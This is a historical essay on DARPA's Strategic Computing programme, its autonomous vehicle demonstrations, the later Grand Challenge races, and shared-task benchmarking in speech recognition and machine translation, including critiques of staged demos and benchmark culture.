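*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, traces the plan to two men who disagreed about research. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software, and expected uses to follow. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would want to know what it was buying and when it would arrive. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around military products. Kahn then agreed to supply the missing dates, but only if the plan named no author. He collected them from researchers around the country, who were told to be ambitious but realistic.

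The plan promised one application for each of the armed services:

- The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army, would find its own way along roads and across open country.
- The Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force, would advise a fighter pilot and take over routine tasks.
- A battle management system, for the Navy, would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group to assess threats and choose a response.

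A pyramid-shaped chart connected these products to the research. Chips were near the bottom, then computer designs, then abilities such as vision and speech, with the applications near the top. Timelines linked the layers by date. For example, DARPA imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h. It estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional machines managed 30 to 40 million. Computers therefore had to become between 250 and 3,300 times faster and fit in 15 cubic feet. DARPA said the applications would "pull" the technology along by creating demands like these.

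This scheme was attractive to a funder because a late demonstration might reveal which layer was holding up the rest. But it required breakthroughs to arrive on schedule. An engineer designing the 1987 vehicle needed to know what vision software would exist that year. The engineer could predict this only if the research was not very adventurous, and would otherwise have to use whatever was already available. Roland and Shiman point out that the plan never explained how to solve this problem.

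Cooper promoted the programme partly by playing up the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation project, although he thought the Japanese were well behind. Congress approved the money in December 1983. A year later, when contractors were already at work, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two members of an expert panel advising the Defense Department, warned that AI was not ready for the applications DARPA had chosen.

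### One kilometre near Denver

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable for the vehicle. He found their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard, though he thought it too easy. A vehicle that fell slightly behind this schedule would therefore have been doing about as well as the researchers had expected.

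In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a contract worth $10.6 million over three and a half years. The company built an eight-wheeled vehicle, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a fibreglass body full of computers. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. To follow a road, the vehicle repeated these steps:

1. A colour video camera took a picture of the ground ahead.
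2. A program looked for the two edges of the road and calculated a series of points along its centre.
3. A second program compared these points with the previous set, rejected them if they looked wrong, and plotted a path.
4. A third program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and heading, and steered to correct the difference.

DARPA had planned the first demonstration for November 1985 but added an earlier one in May, perhaps to have something to show at that year's budget hearings. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, a slow walking pace. The rules let it drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance, and it used vision to steer for 870 metres. DARPA claimed that this was more than 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle. That can't be right, because a Japanese laboratory had a vehicle in 1977 that followed white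 lines at up to 30 km/h. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) mentions the Japanese vehicle in a footnote and gives the best short account of what DARPA's vehicle achieved.

### Plan and results

The table compares the planned speeds with the results that the National Research Council reports. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) gives the planned distances and the planned speeds for 1986 and 1988. Leighty and Lane worked for the Army.

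| Year | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10 km/h over 2 km of road | 3 km/h over 1 km of road |
| 1986 | 20 km/h over 5 km of road, avoiding fixed objects | 10 km/h over 4 km of road |
| 1987 | 5 km/h over 5 km of open desert | Off-road: 3.5 to 5 km/h over several kilometres, with about 75% of runs completed. On roads: a top speed of 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles |
| 1988 | 20 km/h over 20 km of roads, using landmarks | DARPA had dropped the milestones |
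| 1989 | 10 km/h over 20 km of desert | – |
| 1990 | 80 km/h on roads | – |

The sources disagree about some of these numbers. Leighty and Lane give the speed of the first run as 5 km/h, but the distance and time in Roland and Shiman's account support the lower figure. Leighty and Lane also put the 1990 target at 50 km/h, so DARPA may already have lowered it. The 1985 result in the table is from the May run. Roland and Shiman report that the November demonstration called for 10 km/h on straight stretches and that the vehicle passed. If so, it met the first target at least in part.

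On these figures, the vehicle was about a year behind schedule on roads and roughly on schedule off-road, which is respectable given that the researchers had thought the schedule too hard. In its formal demonstration in November 1987, it averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h more than DARPA required, and steered round plastic dustbins in the road.

As a human baseline for the off-road trials, a person also drove the same course in a pickup truck, at 10 km/h. The self-driving vehicle managed between a third and a half of that speed. This comparison is more informative than the planned speed because it accounts for the difficulty of the ground.

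### Routes without surprises

The off-road results have a serious flaw. According to the National Research Council, the organisers worked around the limits of the vehicle's sensors by choosing routes that had no obstacles too small for them to detect. The laser scanner could reliably detect obstacles only if they were at least two to three feet high, but the vehicle had 18 inches of clearance under its body. It could not drive over a 20-inch rock, for example, or reliably detect one.

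This was a sensible precaution, with people on the course and an expensive machine at risk. But it means that the 75% completion rate applies only to ground that suited the vehicle, and nobody could use it to predict how far the vehicle would get on ordinary ground. Developers also tuned their systems to the scenario of each demonstration, as did two later military programmes, Demo II and Demo III. In 2002, fifteen years after the first cross-country run, the Council wrote that tests on unknown terrain mostly "remain to be done".

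Another problem with a target that specified only speed was that a vehicle could meet it either by driving better or by using an easier road. In the same years, a vehicle from the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn, five times the American vehicle's top speed. It relied on the regular shape of a motorway and did not look for obstacles, and a shadow, a puddle or dirt on the road markings could confuse it. Like Harpy in 1976, it did well partly because its task was so restricted.

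### What the dates did to the research

Martin Marietta had to prepare a demonstration every few months. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, its engineers ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track. They had no time for risky ideas, so they bought most of their components ready-made and used methods they could trust to work. One road-following program assumed that the ground was perfectly flat, which made it fast but useless on hills. Another contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park. The pressure for speed also displaced work on problems that are best studied slowly, such as how to divide a picture into regions.

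DARPA had meant the vehicle as a test bed for university research on vision. But it signed the research contracts after the vehicle contract, some not until 1986, so the research had barely begun and couldn't be used in the first demonstrations. Researchers who had work ready to test found that Martin Marietta's computers ran a different operating system from theirs and had no connection to the research network. Carnegie Mellon University asked for its own vehicle and built Navlab, a converted van that moved at 10 centimetres a second in early tests. Journalists didn't watch Navlab's tests, so a failure wouldn't embarrass anyone.

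The demonstrations taught the engineers things they would not have learned indoors. Low autumn sun reflecting off polished pebbles in the tarmac blinded the vision program. Shadows, repair patches and dirt from other vehicles also confused it. A new mount that turned the camera to face into bends made the vehicle weave until it left the road. After about a year, the engineers understood that no single program would follow every kind of road. By 1987 they had also rebuilt the software so that other groups' programs could run on it. That August a team from Hughes, an aerospace company, used the vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which a machine chose its own route and steered around gullies and bushes.

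On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful road demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the project "too much demo-driven". He complained that they spent much of their effort shopping for existing techniques to combine for a show. His university had a rival vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge, but the project's history supports his criticism. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year, but few wanted it. The Army had no plans for such a machine either, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, although the vehicle had passed its formal demonstrations.

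The other two applications went through different kinds of trial. The Navy put a test version of its battle management system in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters, gave it the same data the headquarters received, and let experienced officers use it and ask for changes. Roland and Shiman consider this the most successful of the three applications.

The Pilot's Associate depended on demonstrations in a simulator. In March 1988 Lockheed's version coped with a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission when the situation changed, though Good Science Project notes it took 180 minutes to compute a 30-minute flight. Its final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success". Carl Lizza, an Air Force officer who had worked on the project, thought it a failure and said the cockpit displays' behaviour was "anything but intelligent". An official pass is weak evidence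 because the organisers of a demonstration decide what counts as success. The naval officers were harder to impress with a prepared scenario because they used their system every day.

### Schwartz looks for new ideas

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the month of the vehicle's last review. He thought the agency's budget was too small to force a technology forward. IBM had told him it spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. He compared Strategic Computing to a swimmer struggling against the current towards a chosen point, and thought DARPA should behave like a surfer, who waits for a good wave and rides it.

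Schwartz believed that machine intelligence was possible, but he thought AI was a poor investment at the time because computers were too slow and the existing methods broke down on larger problems. He said that however hard you beat the galley slaves, "you are not going to row to the moon", meaning that more money would not supply the missing ideas.

When Schwartz visited Carnegie Mellon, the researchers gave him a half-hour briefing with figures on their progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. He replied that he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas". One person there concluded that the researchers would have got an F whatever they did. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading figure in expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

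DARPA's combined spending on AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Schwartz cut the budget for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990, but he gave more to speech research and to Navlab, and he started new work on neural networks and machine learning. Parallel computing gained the most. It was Schwartz's own research field, which may have affected his judgement. By 1991 Craig Fields, who had at first pressed for even deeper cuts, had restored much of the basic AI budget.

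The speed milestones showed what the vehicle could do at the time, while Schwartz used his reviews to judge whether the methods behind it had a future. His doubts about expert systems and hand-tuned vision programs were largely justified. But his verdicts depended on whether he had noticed a new idea, so nobody outside his office could check them and researchers had no way to prepare for them. The program managers for AI were soon asking the president of their professional association how anyone could measure progress in the field.

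John Alic, reviewing the history of Strategic Computing in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology), thought it misleading to call the whole programme a failure, because its goals kept changing and there were few measures for judging a mix of research and product development. He also noted that military systems take 15 to 20 years to reach the field, far longer than any of the demonstrations allowed for.

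### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, was already developing the idea that would have helped the vehicle most. He wanted to stop tuning vision programs by hand for every new road, so his system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), learned to steer from examples of human driving.

ALVINN had three layers of simple processing units. The first took in a coarse camera picture of about a thousand points. A small middle layer combined those points, and each unit in the last layer stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove, the system compared its steering direction with the driver's and adjusted the strengths of its connections to reduce the difference. A good driver rarely strays from the lane, so the training examples would not have shown how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau solved this by shifting the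 camera pictures sideways, as if the vehicle had drifted, and calculating the steering that would bring it back.

ALVINN learned which features mattered on each kind of road, without being programmed to look for road edges or painted lines. By 1991 it had driven at over 80 km/h, the speed planned for 1990, according to the National Research Council. It came too late for the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The milestone was a good forecast of how fast a computer would be able to steer, but the plan built around it was a poor guide to the method, because the planners of Strategic Computing had discounted the technique ALVINN used.

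ALVINN steered along roads like those it had trained on, but did not avoid obstacles or plan a route. In 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon system steered a car for about 98% of a roughly 2,800-mile drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the accelerator and brake. Neither result helped predict how a vehicle would perform by itself on ground its builders had never seen.

### The desert races

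In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA doubted that its usual contractors would meet the goal and announced a race, the Grand Challenge, with a prize of $1 million. Companies, universities and groups of hobbyists could enter. DARPA kept the route secret until about two hours before the start, when it gave each team a file of satellite-navigation points. The vehicles then had to drive without human help, and the fastest to finish within ten hours would win.

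| Contest | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles (229 km) of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles (12 km), Carnegie Mellon |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles (212 km) of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 54 minutes, Stanford |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 60 miles (97 km) of streets with traffic | 11 | 6 | 4 hours 10 minutes, Carnegie Mellon |

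In the first race, Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Sandstorm, went further than any other before getting stuck on a bank at a hairpin bend, 5% of the way through the course. The university had been building self-driving vehicles for twenty years, and some had performed very well in demonstrations. But staged runs had not shown how unreliable the technology was on an unfamiliar desert track.

DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again eighteen months later. All but one of the 23 finalists got further than Sandstorm had in 2004, and five completed the course, four of them within the time limit. The courses differed, so the distances aren't strictly comparable, but an improvement from 5% of the route to all of it is far too large to attribute to the terrain.

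Part of Stanford's winning method addressed a problem that had limited the Autonomous Land Vehicle off-road, where it could not see far enough ahead. The lasers on Stanford's car, Stanley, could assess the ground only for the first twenty-odd metres, which was too short a distance for driving fast safely. Software therefore used a camera to record the colours of ground that the lasers had found flat, and searched for the same colours further away. If the track ahead matched, Stanley could speed up. The software kept learning during the drive, so it could adapt when the track changed colour.

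### What a contest fixes

Keeping the route secret removed the worst fault of the earlier demonstrations. Teams could prepare for deserts in general, and some mapped large areas in advance, but they couldn't tune a vehicle to particular bends and rocks. Having a finish line also avoided arguments like those after Harpy's 1976 demonstration, about whether five speakers counted as "many".

Because entry was open, DARPA did not have to guess which teams were good. A team from a Louisiana insurance company finished fourth in 2005, though a review panel probably would not have given it a contract for robot vehicles. DARPA paid the prize only for success, so it could afford to let unpromising teams try. The teams bore most of the risk, and the leading ones spent far more than they could hope to win.

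DARPA still controlled the difficulty of the contest. The 2005 course mostly followed existing desert tracks, and the route file gave the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit for each stretch. Officials paused vehicles by radio to keep them apart, so no vehicle had to deal with moving traffic. A contest organiser could produce results as flattering as any demonstration by choosing an easy course. DARPA reduced this risk by not entering a vehicle of its own.

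The finishing order was also a less reliable measure than whether a vehicle finished. Stanley beat Sandstorm by eleven minutes after nearly seven hours. Another Carnegie Mellon vehicle, H1ghlander, had led for much of the race before its engine began to lose power, a fault unrelated to its sensing or planning. With one run per vehicle, DARPA couldn't tell which team had the best software.

DARPA held the 2007 Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air force base in California. Teams received a map of the roads beforehand but learned which points to visit only minutes before the start. The vehicles had to obey traffic law, take their turn at junctions, park, and share the road with each other and with dozens of cars driven by people. Finishing was no longer enough, so judges also scored how well each vehicle drove. Stanford's vehicle finished first, but Carnegie Mellon's had started later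 and took 19 minutes less. Two of the six finishers, from MIT and Cornell, had collided with each other at low speed.

### From the finish line to a taxi service

Self-driving cars were further from ready in 2007 than they seemed. Google began a project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The project's successor, Waymo, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 8 October 2020, exactly fifteen years after Stanley's victory, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

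Much of that time went into reliability, which a race hardly measures. If all 23 finalists in 2005 had been equally good, and each had a race-ending failure every 87 miles on average, each would have had about a 22% chance of completing the 132 miles. About five vehicles would then have finished, which is how many did. The teams were not equally good, since Stanford and Carnegie Mellon took the top places again in 2007, but the calculation shows that a vehicle could win with a failure rate that would be intolerable in a taxi.

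American drivers have roughly one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of matching that, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. The finishers in the three contests drove about a thousand miles in total.

The contests also left out much of what makes city driving hard. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and it took place in daylight on a dry day. A company running driverless taxis has to deal with all of those, as well as darkness, rain and rare events that no organiser would think to include, such as a firefighter waving traffic the wrong way down a street. It also has to keep sensor prices down and persuade regulators and passengers to trust the car.

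The races did not test whether the Army wanted such vehicles or could use them in combat, though Congress had set its goal with combat use in mind. In 2015, the target year, nearly all of the Army's ground combat vehicles still had crews.

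## Repeated tests on shared data: speech and language research since 1986

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the machine translation committee, published a letter in an acoustics journal attacking research on speech recognition. He compared its appeal to funders with that of "extracting gold from the sea", and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." DARPA still funded five years of speech research, which ended in 1976 with a dispute over whether the winning system had passed its tests. When the agency returned to the subject in the 1980s, its managers needed results that would convince skeptics like Pierce.

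### Pierce's letter and DARPA's answer

Pierce argued that people understand speech largely by guessing from what they already know. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recalls one of Pierce's examples: on a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine could type whatever anyone said only if it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. This was too strong, at least for careful dictation, which programs in the 1990s could transcribe without that intelligence or knowledge.

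His complaint about method was harder to answer. He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody gained any "simple, clear, sure knowledge". Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research after the letter and resumed it some years later, with help from a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

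Liberman's *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015) credits Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, with designing a programme to meet that complaint. Everyone would work on the same task with the same data, and a neutral body would score the results. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) instead credits another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, with proposing the scheme in 1985, and Wayne with organising the first contest in 1987. Neither potential buyers nor researchers liked the idea much. Sceptics who sided with Pierce said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade.

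Sources disagree about when the funding restarted. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) gives 1984, while Liberman says there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. The two dates probably mark different events, since DARPA resumed funding in 1984 but its managers and researchers spent 1985 and 1986 working out how to test the results. Liberman also overstates the gap, because other government agencies kept supporting work on voice technology after DARPA withdrew.

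### How a common task works

The common task method means research organised around one shared task, shared data and scoring by a neutral body. Liberman describes the mature version, which works like this:

1. The funder consults the researchers, then publishes a detailed definition of the task and a plan for testing it.
2. NIST writes the scoring software and gives it to everyone at the start.
3. Every group receives the same data for training its system, along with some practice tests.
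4. NIST holds back other data for the official test, so that nobody can tune a system to it.
5. Each group runs its system on the new data, and NIST scores the output.
6. The groups meet to compare scores, and explain to each other and to the funder how their systems work.

David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, soon to become NIST, set the rules for the first trial in March 1987. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* explains that Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences about naval ships, a collection called Resource Management. Carnegie Mellon and the research company BBN received most of the recordings for training. In the last week of February, the Bureau sent them two test sets of 100 sentences each, one from ten speakers for systems meant to work with any voice, and one from four speakers for systems already trained on those speakers' voices.

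The rules fixed several faults of the 1976 tests. Each group had to process all 100 sentences, without leaving out those its system couldn't interpret. It also had to report results both with a grammar and without one, so that any of about 1,000 words could come next. This stopped groups from choosing a very restrictive grammar and publishing only the higher score it produced.

Three visitors also read sentences aloud at each laboratory, to imitate a live demonstration. The plan was for the system to recognise each of 30 sentences before the visitor read the next, but in half an hour the systems got through only three to five. The rest had to be processed later. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown how slow the systems were.

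The test material should have been kept more secret. BBN, one of the two competitors, had written the 2,200 sentences from which the Bureau drew the test, and both groups had the full list. Pallett noted that some of their grammars had been fitted to this list, including the test sentences. He also let groups reuse the test recordings to compare versions of their systems, and admitted that such extensive reuse "constitutes training on test material".

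### Counting wrong words

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate. Software lines up the system's output with what the speaker said and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Suppose someone says, "Show the ships in the Bering Strait."

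| Spoken | show | the | ships | in | the | Bering | Strait | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | show | – | ship | in | the | Bering | Strait | now |

The system deleted "the", substituted "ship" for "ships" and inserted "now", making three errors in seven spoken words, or 43%. It got five of the seven words right, or 71%, which sounds better because it ignores the inserted word. In March 1987 groups had to report the percentage of words their systems got right, but reporting word-level insertions was optional. A system that inserted extra words could therefore look better than it was, although the sentence scores did penalise it. Each group also used its own scoring software until Pallett and his colleagues wrote a standard program for everyone.

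A system with a low word error rate can still get many sentences wrong. The test sentences for unfamiliar speakers averaged 8.36 words, and a system that gets 5% of words wrong at random will get only about 65% of sentences of that length completely right. The measure also weights all words equally, so transcribing "ships" as "ship" counts as much as getting the name of a port wrong.

The Bureau had planned to use 1,200 test sentences for each kind of system, but cut this to 100 because processing took so long. The 100 sentences for unfamiliar speakers contained 836 words, so an error rate of 5% would be about 42 mistakes. Chance alone could move such a score by about 1.5 percentage points either way, so a one-point difference between two systems would mean very little.

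### A new curve for each task

DARPA kept replacing tasks with harder ones. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) reported plans to replace Resource Management and expand a newer collection about air travel. To collect natural questions about flights, researchers had people talk to a system that seemed to be a computer but was partly operated by a hidden person. The table gives approximate error rates for the best systems on four of the tasks.

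| Task | What people said | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Sentences about ships, read aloud | About 1,000 words | Under 5% by the early 1990s, with a grammar |
| Air travel | Spontaneous questions about flights | Usually under 2,000 words | Under 5% by the mid-1990s |
| Newspaper dictation | Newspaper text, read aloud | 5,000 to more than 20,000 words | Under 10% by the mid-1990s |
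| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | Unrestricted | 20–30% around 2000 |

Someone reading only the last column might think that speech recognition was getting worse. The machine translation committee made this mistake in 1966, when it compared new systems with the 1954 demonstration. NIST avoided it by plotting each task as a separate line, as *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* shows. The error rate for a new task usually starts high and then falls. Changing the task also kept the tests informative, because a test can't rank systems that all get nearly perfect scores. This problem has returned with today's frontier models.

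Liberman found that error rates generally fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. For example, if the error rate starts at 30% and falls by a fifth each year, it will fall by six percentage points in the first year, to 24%, but by only about two and a half in the fifth, to about 10%, even though the rate of progress is the same. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and Liberman thinks a gain of 1% is worth celebrating.

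Conversation was the hardest kind of speech to recognize. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reported that error rates on telephone conversations were still around 25–30% in NIST's tests, about ten times as high as on simpler kinds of speech. Error rates had stopped falling, which could show that current methods had stopped improving but couldn't rule out the discovery of better ones. A funder might reasonably have concluded that the technology had reached its limit, but by 2016 companies were reporting error rates on Switchboard within the range at which human transcribers disagree with one another.

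### Reading messages and translating

Scoring is harder when a system has to extract meaning from text. The Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, took several rounds to develop a proper test. At the first, six groups processed twelve naval reports of ship sightings and battles, ten of which they had received in advance. They had no specific task and no scoring procedure. By the second conference, in 1989, participants had asked for a definite task, and systems had to fill in a form for each event. People scored the forms by hand, and their scores varied too much.

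The third conference, in 1991, used news reports about terrorism in Latin America and partly automated the scoring. Systems also had to ignore irrelevant reports. The fifth, in 1993, covered business ventures and chip manufacturing, in English and Japanese.

Evaluators of such systems usually need two numbers, recall and precision. Suppose the reports contain 100 facts that belong on the forms, and a program enters 60 facts, 45 of them correct. Its recall is 45%, the share of the 100 facts that it found, and its precision is 75%, the share of its entries that were correct. A program can raise its precision by entering only the facts most likely to be correct, or raise its recall by also entering doubtful ones, so a funder who sees only one of the numbers can be badly misled.

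Machine translation has no single right answer to compare with. In 2002, researchers at IBM proposed an automatic score called BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with several human translations of the same text. Developers then began using computers to adjust their systems for the highest BLEU score. Church and Hestness report that the adjustments "worked remarkably well", although they recall the worry that Goodhart's law would apply and bad translations would happen to score well.

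DARPA's GALE programme, which began in 2005, combined common tests with pass-fail targets. Teams built systems to translate Arabic and Chinese text and speech into English, and had to reach a higher accuracy each year to continue. Human editors changed each machine translation as little as possible until it meant the same as a trusted human translation. If a 20-word sentence needed four changes, its error rate was 20%. This was slow and expensive, but a good translation no longer lost marks for using different words, as it could when scores relied on word overlap. The yearly targets also discouraged longer projects, because a team that might lose its contract in twelve months had little reason to try a method that needed three years.

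### What researchers gained

Before the tests, researchers in language technology often announced success without having to prove it. Kenneth Church recalls that each funding proposal in the boom years promised more than the one before, and at the end of each round researchers declared the old problems solved. When he began a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him this problem, and all of grammar, had already been solved. He was nervous about presenting such a modest subject in 1988, but his colleagues were pleased to see something that worked and could stand up to a credible test.

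Liberman compared two conferences to show how thoroughly researchers adopted the method. In 1983, none of the 34 presentations at a conference on applied language processing used a published data set or a formal measure. In 2010, all 274 presentations at the field's main conference used published data and evaluation methods. However, a paper that uses the method isn't necessarily good.

Automatic scoring let researchers find out whether a change was an improvement without waiting for the official test. Liberman says that people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Researchers also learned from each other, because every group had to explain its system when it reported its score. According to the abstract of Liberman's talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the tests began as a protection against fraud and became a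 very effective way to share technical ideas. Liberman has a stake in this, because he directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes much of the shared data.

Companies that had nothing to gain from DARPA also took part, which is better evidence that the tests were informative. AT&T joined the speech tests voluntarily, and IBM joined DARPA evaluations without funding because its managers found them useful.

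Koch and Peterson argue that the tests also settled a scientific dispute over the statistical approach, which many linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". They report that in 1987 BBN's hidden Markov model narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon system that relied on hand-written rules. The statistical approach won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part.

The 1987 result is weak evidence by itself. BBN had trained its system on the voices of the test speakers, and the rules gave each group a lot of freedom over training and grammar. NIST's records also list only four groups in the early tests, fewer than Koch and Peterson's account implies. But hidden Markov models kept winning as the tests improved, which a lucky result in 1987 can't explain.

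DARPA divided the money among several groups, although Koch and Peterson describe the original plan as a competition for a grant. Wayne's 1991 list has ten funded groups in the speech programme alone, including Dragon Systems, which James and Janet Baker founded. A group could therefore come last in one test and still enter the next.

### "One wagon"

In 1992 the organisers of DARPA's speech and language workshop invited five government officials to say something provocative. Wayne chaired the session, and his summary, *Session 14*, includes a warning from John Prange of the NSA, Wayne's home agency. Prange was worried that so many speech groups were using variations on hidden Markov models. He thought the evaluations might be leading researchers to work too much on whatever was easy to evaluate.

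Tim Anderson, who worked on voice controls for Air Force cockpits, thought it unwise for most of the community to ride "one wagon" and suspected the annual tests kept them on it. A visitor said frequent evaluations might be encouraging researchers to "hug the shore". Susan Chipman of the Office of Naval Research disliked the reliance on brute-force statistics without a good theory. She had tried several demonstration systems and found their nonsensical answers more striking than their successes.

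A senior researcher replied that putting less emphasis on evaluation would wreck progress, and that harder problems were the way to get new ideas. An official in the audience added that anyone with an unconventional approach still had to show that it was doing some good. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps a researcher whose new method is worse than the old one now but might be better in five years. Jerry Hobbs had described the same problem with methods for interpreting pronouns. One of the project leaders pointed out that longer grants would help, and the panel agreed.

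The convergence that worried Prange happened partly because the tests worked as intended. If groups share their methods and one method is clearly better, most of them will adopt it. Hidden Markov models were popular in 1992 for good reason, and speech recognition improved greatly with them. The long plateau on conversational speech fits Prange's warning better. Neural networks, which researchers already knew about in 1992, later helped end it. But they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1990s, so it's hard to know how much time the community lost by neglecting them.

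### From a narrow test to a narrow field

Koch and Peterson take the criticism much further. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA and NIST staff, and counted research on five approaches to AI in about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. From 2013, publications on deep learning (the use of large neural networks with many layers) rose sharply, while publications on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". They argue that when accuracy on a benchmark decides whether a paper gets published, the safest plan is to improve the current best system slightly.

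A benchmark that scores only accuracy can also lead researchers to neglect other qualities. Early machine learning papers often had a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which method learned most from little data. Tables of final scores largely replaced these graphs. In such a table, a method that gains one percentage point ranks higher even if it needs a hundred times as much data. Koch and Peterson think the field became more accurate by adopting systems that are harder to explain and use more data and electricity.

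Koch and Peterson's own history shows that benchmarks alone don't cause a monoculture. For about 25 years after the first DARPA contest, several families of methods coexisted, each with its period of popularity. That changed after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design closely resembled one from 1989, but its developers trained a far larger version on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson therefore blame a combination of benchmarks, cheap computing, huge data sets and money from large technology companies.

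AlexNet is also good evidence in favour of benchmarks. Neural networks had been out of fashion, and a panel of experts in 2011 might well have refused to fund a bigger one. The contest let an unfashionable method win in public. Benchmarks seem to put a new idea at a disadvantage while it scores below existing methods, but to help it greatly once it scores above them.

Yann LeCun, who designed the 1989 network, had little patience with colleagues who wanted more theory. He said that preferring methods because they are easier to analyse is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts most of the case against benchmarks, including the complaint that they favour large companies, but defends their record: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Koch and Peterson also think AI made its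 most dramatic progress largely because researchers gave up choosing their own goals and measures, but they object that other methods were neglected as a result. How much was lost depends on what those methods would have achieved, which nobody has measured.

### Godfrey's gap

The research's sponsors had a more practical complaint, that systems did much worse on the tasks they cared about than in standard tests. Jack Godfrey, who helped create Switchboard, noticed this gap, and Church and Hestness call it "Godfrey's gap". They blame it mainly on the assumption that test data will resemble training data, which they compare to students asking what will be on the exam. NIST can make the two sets similar by recording all the data together and then splitting it, but real users bring new topics, slang and microphones.

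Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, found that speech systems worked reasonably well for careful speakers in quiet surroundings like those they had trained in, but that even a little noise could make them much worse. Language systems were also hard to adapt to new tasks. Groups needed a person-year on average to adapt their programs to the terrorism reports of 1991, and Madeleine Bates of BBN said that much of the work behind the best air travel systems couldn't be transferred to other applications. The falling error rate on flight questions was real progress, but a bank that wanted a telephone service would still have had to pay for much of the work again.

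Test scores can also be too low. If the answer key for a photograph says "hat", a system that answers "baseball cap" gets no marks, even though its description may be better. Church and Hestness suggest sending such disagreements to human judges after the test. They criticise tests to improve them, and do not want to go back to when the loudest or best-paid person won the argument.

### Test data that developers never see

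Researchers outside DARPA's programmes copied the shared data and leaderboards more faithfully than the secret tests and neutral scorer. Many popular benchmarks are on the internet, so developers can tune systems to them or accidentally train on the answers. Developers also choose which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that many prominently advertised benchmarks mostly test science subjects, especially mathematics, although their creators claim to measure general knowledge or reasoning. It concludes that such benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement.

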